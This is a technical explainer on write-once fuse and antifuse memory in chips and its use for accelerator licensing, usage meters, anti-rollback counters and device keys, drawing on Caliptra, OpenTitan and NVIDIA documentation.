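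These voltages are well below the 12 to 15 volts of a floating-gate flash cell, but they exceed what any single transistor on a leading-edge chip can safely withstand, so designers have to divide the voltage among several transistors in series. *A 5-V-Program 1-V-Sense Anti-Fuse Technology* (Kulkarni, Ikram and colleagues, 2021) describes an Intel array that reaches 5 volts with a two-stage pump and a 1.8-volt supply. On newer nodes, the insulators in the pump's transistors are thinner too, and *Optimal OTP for Advanced Node and Emerging Applications* (Lee, 2024) explains that designers then have to make those transistors larger. eMemory, where Lee works, eases the problem by adding a voltage divider inside each memory cell.

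An antifuse cell can be small because it needs less current than an eFuse, under 10 milliamperes in eMemory's design. The company says its memory occupies about a tenth of the area of eFuses with the same capacity. Antifuses compare better in large memories, because the pump and switches take up space however few cells they serve. In TSMC's 10-nanometer array, according to Shine Chung, the cells made up only 2.4% of the total area. Intel says the figure for its fuses on Intel 4 is at most 43.8%. For a few hundred bits, antifuses may save no space. An accelerator that already has an antifuse memory for SRAM repairs could store the license data there, adding little more area than the extra cells occupy.

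### Why very thin oxides are hard to break reliably

A thick insulator breaks only after many traps have lined up, so luck averages out and most cells take about as long as each other. In an insulator one or two nanometers thick, two or three traps may be enough, and the timing depends much more on where they happen to fall. Engineers describe the spread with the Weibull distribution, in which the share of cells broken by time t is

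F(t) = 1 − exp[−(t/η)^β]

Here η is the time by which 63% of the cells have broken down, and β measures how tightly their breakdown times cluster. As a rough guide, β is about 1 for insulators about 2 nanometers thick and several times higher at 5 nanometers.

Among a million cells with β = 4, the slowest takes about twice as long to break as a typical cell, and the fastest about a thirtieth as long. With β = 1, the slowest takes 20 times as long as a typical cell, and the fastest takes less than a millionth as long as the slowest, so a pulse long enough for the slowest cell is far too long for most of the others. Unselected cells that share a wire with the selected cell also receive part of the voltage, and a few of them may break.

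*Achieving Reliable and Secure SoC Designs with Advanced OTP IP* (Balachandran, 2025), written for the chip-design company Synopsys, distinguishes hard breaks from soft ones, which form an incomplete filament that may pass too little current to register. A soft break can also weaken with age until the written bit looks unwritten, a failure engineers call bake-out. Balachandran adds that thin insulators leak even when intact, so an unwritten bit may be misread as a written one.

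Raising the voltage helps avoid soft breaks, but too high a voltage can produce a fuse instead of an antifuse. In Steve Chung's transistors, fields of 27 to 38 megavolts per centimeter produced hard breaks and weaker fields produced soft ones. Above 38 megavolts per centimeter, the field pulled oxygen out of the layer next to the channel and left a porous gap that blocked the current, which made the transistor a fuse. This happened in the 4-volt test. With a pulse of 4.5 volts for 5.6 microseconds, only 51% of the cells in one array became antifuses. Chung proposes using the porous gap as a third type of OTP memory, and has shown it at 28 and 14 nanometers.

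By 2021, TSMC had built a 16-kilobit antifuse array on its 5-nanometer process, and suppliers now sell antifuse memory for 3-nanometer chips. In 2019, Shine Chung had considered antifuses hard to make work below 14 to 16 nanometers. Thin insulators did make the surrounding circuits harder to design.

### Published figures

The table gives results as the memories' developers or competitors reported them. The figures for the 65-nanometer silicide array come from *A Compact eFUSE Programmable Array Memory for SOI CMOS*, those for the second 32-nanometer fuse from *A 1.25um2 Cell 32Kb Electrical Fuse Memory in 32nm CMOS*, and those for TSMC's 5-nanometer antifuse from *A 16-kb Antifuse One-Time-Programmable Memory* (Chou, Chen and colleagues, 2021).

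| Device | Node, year | Cell area (µm²) | Write voltage and current | Write time | Retention or error rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silicide eFuse, IBM and Infineon | 120 nm, 2002 | – | 3.3 V, 10 mA | 200 µs | Passed reliability tests in a 16-megabit memory chip | Kothandaraman and colleagues |
| Silicide eFuse array | 65 nm, 2007 | 6.2 | 1.5 V | 20 µs | – | *A Compact eFUSE Programmable Array Memory for SOI CMOS* |
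| Metal eFuse, Intel | 32 nm, 2009 | 1.37 | 2 V | 1 µs | All writes succeeded | *High-Density 3-D Metal-Fuse PROM featuring 1.37um2 1T1R Bit Cell* |
| eFuse, 32-kilobit array | 32 nm, 2009 | 1.25 | 2.5 V, 6 mA | 0.5 µs | – | *A 1.25um2 Cell 32Kb Electrical Fuse Memory in 32nm CMOS* |
| Metal eFuse, Intel, dense cell | 22 nm, 2016 | 2.05 | 2.2 V | – | – | Kulkarni and colleagues (2016) |
| Metal eFuse, Intel, low-voltage cell | 22 nm, 2016 | 16.4 | 1.6 V | 50 µs | – | Kulkarni and colleagues (2016); time from Shine Chung |
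| Metal eFuse, Intel | Intel 4, 2022 | – | 1.6–2.1 V, tens of mA | – | Over 99.9% of bits written correctly | Hutchins and colleagues |
| Antifuse, Intel | 32 nm, 2012 | – | 4.5 V | 200 µs | – | Shine Chung |
| Antifuse, TSMC, 32-kilobit array | 10 nm, 2017 | – | 5.4 V | – | – | Shine Chung |
| Antifuse, Intel | 22 nm FinFET, 2021 | – | 5 V | – | 99.99% yield | Kulkarni and colleagues (2021) |
| Antifuse, TSMC, 16-kilobit array | 5 nm, 2021 | – | – | – | 10 years at 125 °C; under 1 wrong bit per million | Chou and colleagues |
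| Antifuse, eMemory | Advanced nodes, 2026 | Whole memory about a tenth of an eFuse memory | Under 10 mA | – | – | eMemory |

### Making single bits dependable

TSMC has published two error rates for its 5-nanometer array. The journal letter gives fewer than one wrong bit per million, while Chou, Li and colleagues give fewer than one per billion in their summary of the same work on TSMC's research website. One 16-kilobit array in 61 would contain a wrong bit at the higher rate, and one in 61,000 at the lower. A private key would need some correction at either rate, since a single wrong bit makes the key useless and a data center may have tens of thousands of chips.

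Testing cannot remove the problem entirely. Shine Chung points out in *I-fuse* that the only full test of an OTP bit is to write it, which uses it up. The factory can check for leaky cells before writing and read back every bit it writes. Synopsys adds enough spare cells to each word of its memory to correct a leaky bit or a failed write, and can replace whole words if necessary.

Redundancy can protect against bits that fail after the chip leaves the factory. The simplest method is to store each bit in two cells. If the main danger is that blown eFuses reconnect, the chip can treat the bit as written when either link is open. A written bit is then misread only if both links reconnect. If each reconnects independently with probability p, the chance of this error falls from p to p². But this rule roughly doubles the chance that an unwritten bit reads as written, because a fault in either cell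 is enough.

Three cells and a majority vote protect against errors in both directions. The vote is wrong only when at least two cells fail, which has a probability of 3p² − 2p³. If p is one in a million, that is about three in a trillion. These figures assume that the cells fail independently, but a weak write pulse that affects every copy may cause them to fail together.

An error-correcting code uses fewer cells. The chip calculates a few check bits from each word of data and stores them with it. When it reads the word, it recalculates the check bits, and the pattern of mismatches identifies the wrong bit. A standard code for 32 data bits needs seven check bits, corrects any single error and detects any two. The 39-bit word then fails only if at least two bits are wrong. There are 39 × 38/2 = 741 pairs of bits, so if each bit has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, the probability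 of failure is about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰. For 500 bits of license data, stored in 16 words, roughly one chip in 84 million would have an uncorrectable error, compared with one in 2,000 without correction.

With OTP memory, the code works only if the chip writes the entire word at once. If one data bit changed later, several check bits would have to change too, and some of those would have to return to unwritten. The code suits keys because the factory writes them once. Duplicate cells or voting work better for a counter that adds one bit at a time.

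### What a chip designer can buy in 2026

Few accelerator companies need to develop their own OTP memory, because they can license a finished design and place it on their die. Before selling such a design widely, the supplier usually has it qualified, meaning that test chips made in the process it was designed for pass reliability tests.

eMemory has qualified its antifuse memory, NeoFuse, on a series of TSMC's leading-edge processes. Yole Group's *eMemory's Security-Enhanced OTP IP Qualified on TSMC N6 Process* records the one in the 7-nanometer family. N5 followed in April 2023, according to eMemory (2023), and N4P in January 2024. eMemory (2024) states that the N4P version needs no additional masks. By July 2024 the memory had also qualified on N5A, the version of the 5-nanometer process for cars.

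N3P, a 3-nanometer process, came in June 2025. eMemory (2025) offers up to 4K × 40 bits (163,840 bits) of OTP memory on that process, with support for error correction and voting. If each 40-bit word holds 32 data bits and seven check bits, the memory can hold 131,072 bits of data, over 250 times what licensing needs in ordinary binary form. NVIDIA's Rubin and Google's Ironwood are N3P chips. Neither company has said whose OTP memory it uses, but eMemory reported that several customers with N3P designs were approaching mass production.

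Synopsys, a second supplier, sells antifuse memories of 16 to 256 kilobits for nodes of 7 nanometers and below. It lists working silicon on TSMC's N7, N7A, N6, N5, N5A, N4P and N3P, and states that its memory needs no extra masks or process steps. With two suppliers on N3P and Intel's own fuses on Intel 4, write-once memory is readily available for most new accelerators.

Neither eMemory nor Synopsys appears to have announced a finished qualification of OTP memory on a 2-nanometer process. Quartr's *eMemory Technology (3529) Q3 2025 earnings summary* lists a 2-nanometer OTP memory in development with TSMC, and Quartr's summary for the second quarter of 2026, published in August, still describes it as in development. AMD's MI455X combines 2-nanometer and 3-nanometer dies, so a designer of such a chip could put the OTP memory on a 3-nanometer die or use a fuse from the manufacturer.

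SMIC makes Huawei's Ascend 950, but the leading-edge processes on both suppliers' lists are all TSMC's. SMIC or Huawei would therefore have to supply the memory design, though a 7-nanometer-class process already makes the wires and transistors that a fuse or antifuse requires.

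## Counting with bits that can be set only once

Write-once memory suits device keys because they never change. But the minimum firmware version, the last license used and the usage meter are counters, and a counter cannot use ordinary binary if the chip can never clear its bits.

### The limit on increments

Suppose a chip keeps a counter in n write-once bits that all start at 0. After a power outage, the chip can recover the count only from the pattern of set bits, so each count needs its own pattern. The chip can change the pattern only by setting more bits, so each increment must set at least one. The counter can therefore go up at most n times. This limit holds for any encoding, because the argument doesn't depend on which pattern represents which count.

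Ordinary binary counting fails at the second step, from 1 (01) to 2 (10), because it requires clearing the right bit as well as setting the left one. Setting only the left bit gives 11, which is 3. A counter could skip values and run 0, 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on, but a 9-bit field could then go up only nine times, compared with 511 times in rewritable memory.

The patterns 0001, 0011, 0111 and 1111 are a thermometer code, which writes the number k as k set bits, filled in from one end. It allows n increments in n bits, the most any code can allow.

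The length of such a counter depends on how many times it goes up. For 380 licenses, the record of the last license used takes 9 bits in rewritable memory but about 380 write-once bits. A usage meter that counted single clock cycles would need 3.8 × 10¹⁷ write-once bits instead of 59 rewritable ones. A write-once meter therefore has to record work in much larger steps.

### Codes that rewrite data in write-once memory

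The cryptographers Ronald Rivest and Adi Shamir showed in 1982 that write-once memory can hold changing data in less space than one might expect. Their best-known code stores a two-bit value, and later replaces it with a different one, in three write-once bits:

| Value | Pattern at the first write | Pattern at the second write |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 000 | 111 |
| 01 | 001 | 110 |
| 10 | 010 | 101 |
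| 11 | 100 | 011 |

If the first value is 01, the memory reads 001. To replace it with 10, the chip sets the left bit and gets 101. Every change from one value to another works this way, without clearing any bits. A pattern with at most one set bit comes from the first write, and any other pattern comes from the second, so the number of set bits determines which column to use.

Using fresh bits for each value would take four bits, so the code saves a quarter of them. A 384-bit setting that changes once would take 576 bits instead of 768. Counting both writes, this code stores 1.33 bits of data per memory bit, while better two-write codes can store up to log₂3, or about 1.58. *Multiple Error-Correcting WOM-Codes* (Yaakobi, Siegel and colleagues, 2012) describes codes of this type that also correct errors.

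The three-bit code saves bits when the chip may write any of several values, because the position of a newly set bit then carries information as well as the fact that it is set. A counter does not get this saving, because each increment allows only one next value. In the three-bit code, 0 is 000, 1 is 001 and 2 is 101, but 3 is 011, which would require clearing the left bit. The counter can therefore be incremented only twice, whereas a thermometer code would allow three increments with the same three bits.

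### A usage budget for five years

A meter that sets one bit per hour needs 43,800 bits to record five years of continuous running, and one that sets one bit per day needs 1,825. If the chip keeps three copies of each bit to guard against faults, it needs three times as many.

| Size of step | Bits | With three copies |
|---|---|---|
| One minute | 2,628,000 | 7,884,000 |
| One hour | 43,800 | 131,400 |
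| One day | 1,825 | 5,475 |
| One license of 4.8 days | About 380 | About 1,140 |

The memory that eMemory offers for TSMC's N3P process has at most 163,840 bits. A meter that records each hour in triplicate would use four-fifths of them, and one that records each day would use about 3%. A meter that records each minute would not fit.

As with an hourly save in rewritable memory, the chip has to charge for each step before the work begins, or the owner could cut the power just before the step ends and pay nothing. With write-once bits, it can do so as follows:

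1. When licensed work is about to begin, the chip sets the next bit of the meter and checks that it is set.
2. The chip adds a quota of q hours to an allowance in volatile memory, and counts the allowance down as it works.
3. When the allowance reaches zero, the chip sets another bit and receives another q hours.
4. If the power fails, the rest of the allowance disappears, and the chip has to set a new bit before it resumes.

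This reserve-ahead method has a simple upper bound. If the chip works for h hours between one power-up and the next outage, it sets h/q bits, rounded up, which is less than h/q + 1. Adding up all the power-ups gives

bits used ≤ H/q + P

where H is the total number of hours worked and P is the number of power-ups. With H = 43,800, q = 24 and P = 500, the meter needs at most 1,825 + 500 = 2,325 bits, or 6,975 with three copies.

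An honest operator still loses up to q hours of allowance at each outage. With 500 power-ups, about one every three and a half days, the losses could reach 12,000 hours, or 27% of the work the chip does. If outages come at random moments, the average loss is closer to half that.

| Quota (hours) | Bits, at most | Hours forfeited, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44,300 | 500 |
| 6 | 7,800 | 3,000 |
| 24 | 2,325 | 12,000 |
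| 168 (one week) | 760 | 84,000 |

Weekly quotas save few bits and could lose nearly twice as many hours as the chip works. A designer with M bits available can rearrange the formula to get the quota, q = H/(M − P). With 10,000 bits, the quota is 4.6 hours and the losses are at most 2,300 hours, or about 5%. Storing three copies of that meter would take 30,000 bits, less than a fifth of the N3P memory.

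The operator can reduce the losses further by timing planned shutdowns for the end of a quota. A restart that leaves the power on need not lose any of the allowance, provided the memory that holds it is not cleared. The issuer could also pad its licenses to cover expected losses, but a data center with very reliable power would then get more work from each license than the issuer intended.

A chip can treat each license as one quota, setting a single bit when it accepts the license and keeping the remaining allowance in volatile memory. Petrie's licensing design counts licenses in antifuses. However, a power outage would erase the allowance in volatile memory, which could forfeit up to 4.8 days with the sample license.

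### Version counters in existing chips

Firmware versions change much less often than a usage meter, and manufacturers already count them in fuses. NVIDIA does this in DRIVE, its line of computers for cars, and calls the method ratcheting. NVIDIA's *Ratcheting* lists two fuse fields for most of the firmware that the company supplies. The first holds a 7-bit binary number, from 0 to 127, which the factory burns (writes) and software cannot change. The second has 32 bits in thermometer code, for updates after the computer leaves the factory. The chip adds the two values to get its minimum firmware version.

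The factory field can use binary because it is written only once on each chip. Suppose the minimum version is now 8. A new chip leaves the factory with 8 in its binary field and all 32 thermometer bits unused. A chip made when the minimum was 3 still has 3 in its binary field and has since burned five thermometer bits. Each chip burns thermometer bits only for versions that NVIDIA retires after the chip is made, so 39 fuses can represent minimums as high as 159. This method would not reduce the number of fuses a usage meter needs, since every chip starts with zero hours of use.

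Some DRIVE components get fewer fuses. NVIDIA splits one 7-bit factory field into 3, 2 and 2 bits for the firmware of three small helper processors, and gives each processor 16 thermometer bits.

NVIDIA's *Rollback Protection*, which covers the Jetson Orin computers for robots and similar machines, explains that the processor has too few fuses to give each piece of boot software its own counter. Instead, one 128-bit counter protects a configuration file that lists the minimum versions of 15 other components. In NVIDIA's example, the file requires at least version 3 of UEFI, the program that starts the operating system, but someone installs version 1. At the next start, the boot software compares the two numbers and stops. Once the fuse counter has advanced, restoring an older configuration file would not get around this check, because the file's own version would be below the counter.

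One counter can protect a table of any length in this way, provided that a trusted party signs each new version. Raising any component's minimum requires a new file and uses up one of the 128 steps, which is acceptable for a table that changes a few times a year.

CHIPS Alliance, an industry group for open chip designs, publishes Caliptra, an open-source root of trust that chip companies can build into their own processors. The ROM specification in the group's *Caliptra* gives the minimum firmware version a 128-bit field. The group's *ROM Fuses* recommends three copies of each bit, for a total of 384 fuses, and a thermometer code for the version. Version 1 is then 000111 at the low end of the field, and version 2 is 111111. *ROM Fuses* also warns against error-correcting codes for counters, whose bits the chip burns at different times.

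Caliptra's recommended layout treats a bit as set if any of its three copies is set. CHIPS Alliance's *Security Version Number (SVN) Anti-Rollback Specification* recommends this over a majority vote because a write-once bit is far more likely to stick at 0 than to turn into a 1 by itself. In a usage meter, the rule favors the issuer because it protects against lost 1s, which would give the owner a free quota, at the risk of counting stray 1s, which would take a quota away.

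Chip companies can choose an arrangement other than the recommended three copies. CHIPS Alliance's reference map reserves 128 bits for the version field, so the fuse hardware would have to supply the extra copies. If software kept three copies within those 128 bits, the counter would have only 42 steps.

Microchip's *Holding Registers* gives another example, a root of trust with a 255-bit anti-rollback counter in eFuses. The table lists how far each counter can advance after the chip leaves the factory.

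| Counter | Write-once bits | Steps in use | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRIVE, early boot firmware | 7 binary, 32 thermometer | 32 | NVIDIA |
| DRIVE, firmware of one helper processor | 2 or 3 binary, 16 thermometer | 16 | NVIDIA |
| Jetson Orin, configuration file | 128 | 128 | NVIDIA |
| Caliptra, firmware version | 128, ideally in three copies | 128 | CHIPS Alliance |
| Caliptra, transfers of ownership | 256 | 256 | CHIPS Alliance |
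| Microchip root of trust, anti-rollback | 255 | Up to 255 | Microchip |

None of these counters has more than 256 steps. A record of 380 licenses would need about 1.5 times as many, and the daily reserve-ahead meter nine times as many. Both could use existing kinds of circuit, but they would need more write-once memory than chip designers have so far given to counters.

### From a signed version number to a burned fuse

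Two small processors share the work of an update. Caliptra checks the firmware, and a controller called the MCU reads and burns the fuses. Both start from read-only code fixed at manufacture. Suppose the version counter stands at 7 and the maker discovers a flaw in version 7 of Caliptra's firmware.

1. The maker releases repaired firmware with the security version 8. The number is in the firmware's table of contents. A signed header contains a hash of that table, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the table does, so nobody can alter the number without detection.
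2. At the next start from power-off, the MCU reads the fuses and copies their values to Caliptra.
3. Caliptra checks the signatures and the hash, then compares the versions. It accepts the firmware because 8 is at least 7.
4. Because 8 is higher than the stored value, Caliptra asks the MCU to advance the counter.
5. The MCU burns the eighth bit.
6. At every later start, version 7 fails the comparison in step 3, even though its signature is still valid.

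For components elsewhere on the chip, the maker can set the minimum version that a release imposes separately from the release's own version number. CHIPS Alliance gives the example of a release numbered 10 with a minimum of 7. An operator who has trouble with it can go back to versions 7 to 9 until a later release raises the minimum. To guard against the same problem, DRIVE can hold two sets of boot software, one as a backup, and burns fuses only up to the older version so that the backup still starts.

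Caliptra's fuses change only while the MCU is running its read-only code, before any replaceable firmware takes control. In DRIVE, a bootloader burns the fuses and, on computers with secure boot switched on, locks them before the operating system starts. These rules suit version numbers, which change only when new firmware arrives. But a usage meter has to set a bit every few hours while the chip is running its owner's programs. It would need either a circuit that can set only the meter's next bit or a way for the chip to return to its read-only code once per quota without losing power.

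### When the owner controls the power

Burning a fuse at the wrong voltage or temperature can leave a weak bit that later reads as unwritten. DRIVE's bootloader therefore checks the chip's main supply voltage, the separate voltage that writes the fuses, and the chip's temperature before burning. If any is unsuitable, the bootloader continues booting without burning the fuse and tries again at the next boot. NVIDIA's *External Factors for Fuse Burning* gives the same rule for a newer version of the software.

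This is sensible for a car. A driver whose battery is weak on a cold morning still needs the car to start, and the next attempt at the burn will probably succeed. The counter protects the car against someone else's old software, so the car's owner has no reason to prevent the burn.

The owner of a licensed accelerator has a reason to keep the counter from advancing, and controls both the power supply and the cooling. Under DRIVE's rule, an owner could do this by keeping conditions slightly outside the permitted range at every start, and the chip would still work. The same would happen with any design that carries on after a failed burn.

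The remedy is for the chip to burn the bit, read it back, and only then add the quota or accept the license. If the burn fails, the chip does no licensed work until a later attempt succeeds, so an owner who prevents the burn only idles the chip. Honest operators lose some reliability, because a fault in the fuse supply stops an accelerator that could otherwise keep running. The chip could reduce this risk by burning the next bit an hour or two before the current quota runs out, which leaves time for several attempts.

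Checking a burn requires reading the fuse itself. In *Fusing BootSecurityInfo & SecurityMode fails on Orin AGX*, a user on NVIDIA's developer forum reported that fuses on some Jetson boards kept their original values although the burning script returned no error. Caliptra's specification requires the MCU to read back at least one of its version fields after a burn.

An owner who controls the voltage might also burn a bit weakly, so that it passes the check but fades later. The chip can guard against this by using a stricter threshold for the check than for ordinary reads, so that only a clean burn passes. A designer can also remove the separate fuse supply and generate the writing voltage on the die, as Intel's charge pump does. The owner could then weaken the burn only by lowering the supply that also powers the logic, which is easier for the chip to detect.

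Confirming the burn works less well for firmware versions. New firmware can block all work until the counter has advanced, but an owner who prefers the old firmware can choose never to install the new one. The counter then stays where it is and the old release keeps passing the check, so an anti-rollback counter protects a chip only after the chip has run the newer firmware once.

The issuer of licenses could give owners a reason to update by requiring proof of the counter's value before it issues the next license. Caliptra provides a basis for such proof. It derives a signing key from the firmware's version, the value in the fuses and other measurements, so a chip with a different fuse value has a different key. But this requirement affects only owners who need the next license. If the flaw in the old release lets the chip run without one, the owner can ignore both the update and the issuer.

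### Interrupted burns

Power can fail during a burn, by accident or because the owner cuts it. With a thermometer code, an interrupted burn cannot lower the count, because burning can only set more bits. CHIPS Alliance says this holds for Caliptra, and that the chip completes the burn at the next start.

If the power fails after only one of a bit's three copies has been burned, the bit already reads as set, because one copy is enough. The read-only code burns a field only when the requested version is higher than the stored one, so if it checks nothing else, it will not burn the other two copies, and the bit will depend on a single fuse for the rest of the chip's life. Comparing the three copies at each start and burning any that are still unset would repair this.

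A usage meter should burn a bit before it grants the corresponding quota, so that an owner who cuts the power during the burn has not yet received the quota. At the next start, the interrupted bit reads either as set, in which case the owner has lost a quota, or as unset, in which case the chip burns it again. The chip should grant a quota only for a bit that it has burned and checked since the power came on, never for a set bit that it finds at start-up. Otherwise, the owner could collect the same quota again after every restart.

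### Advancing a counter too far

Because the counter never goes down, malicious software that could burn every bit of the version field would leave the chip permanently unable to run any existing firmware. DRIVE's lock is meant to prevent this attack, which NVIDIA calls "malicious over-ratcheting". In Caliptra, only a signed release can trigger a burn, so an attacker who takes over the running firmware still cannot advance the counter.

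The maker can cause the same damage by mistake if it signs a release whose minimum is too high. CHIPS Alliance notes that the only way to recover is to issue a new release whose version is at least the minimum set in the fuses. That would get the chips running again but would not restore the wasted steps. When the steps run out, a Caliptra chip keeps enforcing the highest minimum and can no longer retire newer releases. NVIDIA's *Fuse Operations* strongly recommends that people who burn Jetson fuses by hand first use a test mode, which goes through the preparation and checks without burning anything.

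A usage meter has to behave differently when it is full. The chip must stop, because otherwise it would run unmetered. This makes exhaustion a more serious threat. With the reserve-ahead method, each loss of power can use up one bit. Sabotage or a faulty power supply that interrupted the chip every five minutes could use up all 2,325 bits in about eight days. A compulsory half-hour wait before the first burn after each power-up would extend that to about eight weeks, long enough for an operator to notice. Over 500 ordinary power-ups, the waits would total 250 hours.

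Some existing designs also have a fuse that enables or disables the counter. DRIVE updates its version fuses in the field only if the computer's manufacturer has burned a one-bit opt-in fuse, and only software enforces that condition. NVIDIA's *Version Control and Anti-Rollback*, part of the 2026 guide to DRIVE, still lists the opt-in fuse. Caliptra's counter, by contrast, is active from the start, and burning a fuse turns off both the version check and further updates to the counter. The specification says that makers must never burn this fuse on production chips, and recommends extra checks in read-only code to ensure this.

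An opt-in fuse is safer for licensing because the factory can burn it before the chip is sold, and the owner can't reverse it. With Caliptra's arrangement, an owner who found a way to burn one particular bit would permanently disable the protection.

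## Keeping keys in one-time-programmable memory

Keys suit write-once memory better than counters do because the factory writes each key once and in full, so a key needs no spare bits for later values and an error-correcting code can protect it. The reference memory that CHIPS Alliance describes for Caliptra, its open-source root of trust, has room for six check bits with every 16 bits of data. A 384-bit value then takes 528 bits, whereas three copies would take 1,152.

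### Secret data and unchangeable data

A chip's own private key must be secret. The keys that check signatures on firmware and licenses are public, so an owner gains nothing by reading them. But an owner who could replace them could sign firmware that ignores licensing, so they must be unchangeable. The same goes for the chip's serial number and for revocation bits, which mark signing keys the chip must no longer accept.

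The fuse map that CHIPS Alliance (2025) published for Caliptra contains both kinds of data:

| Field | Bits | Secret? | When written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device seed, scrambled | 512 | Yes | At the factory |
| Field entropy (a random number the owner can add), scrambled | 256 | Yes | In the field |
| Hash of the maker's signing keys | 384 | No | At the factory |
| Hash of the owner's signing keys | 384 | No | In the field |
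| Revocation bits for the maker's keys | 40 | No | In the field |
| Identity details, including the serial number | 352 | No | At the factory |
| Hash of a debugging password | 512 | No | At the factory |

These fields total 2,440 bits, less than 2% of the data that eMemory's largest N3P memory can hold.

The fuses hold hashes because some public keys are very long. A key for ML-DSA, a signature method designed to resist quantum computers, has 20,736 bits. The firmware file supplies the full key, and Caliptra checks it in four steps:

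1. It hashes a list of key fingerprints in the file and compares the result with the fuses.
2. It hashes the public key and compares the result with the matching entry in the list.
3. It checks that nobody has burned the revocation bit for that entry.
4. It uses the key to check the firmware's signature.

One 384-bit hash can cover several keys. A licensed chip could store a hash of the issuer's keys in the same way, or keep the issuer's key inside signed firmware, where only the chip's maker could change it.

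Write-once memory gives a stored key hash some protection against replacement. About half of the hash's 384 bits are already 1, and an attacker can only change 0s to 1s. To substitute another key, the attacker would need one whose hash has a 1 in all of those roughly 192 positions. The chance that any given key fits is about 2⁻¹⁹², or one in 6 × 10⁵⁷. An empty field has no such protection, because whoever writes to it first chooses the key.

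### From seed to identity

Caliptra stores a seed instead of its private keys and recalculates the same keys from the seed each time it powers on. This saves space, since a full ML-DSA private key would take 39,168 bits.

The calculation uses HMAC, a function that combines a secret with other data and cannot practically be run backwards. If S is the seed and F is the field entropy, Caliptra calculates two intermediate secrets:

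C₁ = KDF(S, "idevid_cdi")

C₂ = HMAC(HMAC(C₁, "ldevid_cdi"), F)

KDF is a key-derivation function built from HMAC, and the words in quotation marks are fixed labels. C₁ leads to the manufacturer identity, which stays the same for the chip's whole life. C₂ leads to the owner identity, which changes if the owner burns new field entropy. CHIPS Alliance gives this sequence:

1. Hardware loads the scrambled seed and field entropy from the fuses.
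2. A dedicated circuit unscrambles both with a 256-bit obfuscation key and puts them in a key vault. Caliptra's code can tell the cryptographic circuits which slot of the vault to use, but it does not handle the secrets directly.
3. Caliptra erases the obfuscation key and the copies it loaded from the fuses.
4. It calculates C₁, erases the seed from the vault and derives the manufacturer key pair from C₁.
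5. It calculates C₂, which replaces C₁ in the vault, then erases the field entropy and derives the owner key pair from C₂.
6. It signs a certificate for the owner's public key with the manufacturer's private key, then erases that private key.

Caliptra loads replaceable firmware only after this. A flaw in that firmware therefore cannot expose the seed or the manufacturer's private key if the hardware blocks software from reading the secret fuses, as the specification requires. The firmware signs with its own key, and a certificate chain links that key to the manufacturer identity.

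A license issuer would have to rely on the manufacturer identity, because an owner could change the owner identity. The current reference map divides the field entropy into four slots, and filling each one gives the chip a new owner identity, so one chip could have five in turn, including the original.

### Who could learn the seed

The chip's designer chooses the obfuscation key shortly before sending the finished design to the factory. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Integration Specification* requires the designer to keep the key from becoming common knowledge, but engineers who handle the final files could learn it, as could the factory, which receives the whole layout. No one can work out a chip's identity from the key alone, because the seeds do not exist yet.

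CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide* has the factory burn the seed after the first round of tests, during which the test equipment has wide access to the chip's internals. The seed can come from outside the chip, for example from a hardware security module, a sealed computer that generates and guards keys. The module and any equipment that carries the seed to the fuses could then leak it, or burn it into several chips and give them the same identity.

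Alternatively, Caliptra's own random number generator can produce the seed, and its read-only code can send it straight to the fuse controller. The tester then receives only a pass or fail result. This is the better choice for licensing because it leaves no list of seeds at the factory to steal. However, a designer who made the generator's output predictable could work out every seed.

The factory must then certify the new identity. Caliptra produces a request containing its public key, and a hardware security module on an isolated network signs a certificate for that key. In the first version of Caliptra, an attacker on the production line could swap in a request containing a different key and obtain a genuine certificate for a fake chip. Version 2 authenticates the request with a second secret built into the design.

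That secret is the same in every chip of the design, and the obfuscation key may be too. CHIPS Alliance advises makers to assume that such shared secrets have low value, which falls to zero over several quarters, because an attacker can extract them by taking one chip apart and the loss of one chip will go unnoticed. The authentication therefore helps most against attackers who have not yet obtained a chip, and the maker still has to guard the production line.

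After a chip leaves the factory, a thief in the supply chain has plenty of time to try to extract its secrets by disturbing its voltage or measuring its power use. Buyers can protect themselves with field entropy, a fresh random number that they burn into the chip on arrival. They then register the resulting owner identity, which a thief who extracted the seed earlier cannot calculate from the seed alone.

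Field entropy does not help an issuer whose adversary is the chip's owner, because the issuer needs an identity that the owner cannot renew. The manufacturer identity meets that need, but nobody can renew it after a leak, which is why CHIPS Alliance wants users to depend less on it. If a seed leaks, the issuer can only stop accepting that chip.

### Locking the fuses

The fuse controller divides its memory into partitions. Each has a field for a digest, a short value calculated from the partition's contents. After the factory burns the seed, Caliptra's read-only code makes the controller calculate and burn the digest for the seed's partition. From then on, the controller blocks writes to that partition except to erase it. Revocation bits and version counters have to change later, so the factory leaves their partitions unlocked.

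OpenTitan, another open-source root of trust, works in a similar way. Its *Theory of Operation* lists separate secret partitions for test passwords, for the keys that scramble its memories, and for the root key and its seed. A digest locks each partition.

Locking protects the seed's secrecy as well as its value. An attacker who could still burn single bits of the seed could burn one and check the chip's public key at the next start. The key would change only if the bit had been 0, so after 512 attempts the attacker would know the whole scrambled seed. As a second safeguard, the controller returns an error if anyone tries to write to a location that already holds data, according to OpenTitan's *Programmer's Guide*. That check is mainly meant to prevent damage to the memory.

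Caliptra also uses fuses to record the chip's lifecycle stage, from testing through manufacturing to production. The chip can only move forward through these stages, so an owner cannot return a finished accelerator to the factory state and burn a new identity into it.

### Erasing secrets

When a chip reaches the end of its life, its maker or owner may want to destroy its secrets so that no one can extract an identity from the scrapped chip that an issuer still accepts. Burned fuses cannot return to 0, so the chip erases a seed by burning its remaining zeros. Every erased seed then reads as 512 ones. About half the bits of a random seed are already 1, so this takes roughly 256 burns.

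Caliptra's erasure command works on whole partitions. It overwrites a marker first, so that a power failure partway through does not show up as a memory error. It then overwrites the seed and the digest, and checks that everything reads back as ones.

An attacker could also use erasure to ruin a working chip. CHIPS Alliance requires authorization for the erasure command in chips that seek certification under FIPS 140-3, a US government standard for cryptographic equipment. But according to the provisioning guide, a chip can enter its final "scrap" state, which erases all secret fuses, from any other state without a password. A data center would need some other way to control who can request that change.

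### Revoking a signing key

If someone steals a key that signs firmware, the maker can burn that key's revocation bit and sign later releases with one of its spare keys. The current CHIPS Alliance reference map has space for 16 hashes of the maker's keys, and each hash can cover four keys for ECDSA, a widely used signature method, so a chip could accept up to 64 such keys in turn. The maker has to create the spare keys before the chip leaves the factory, then keep them safe for years.

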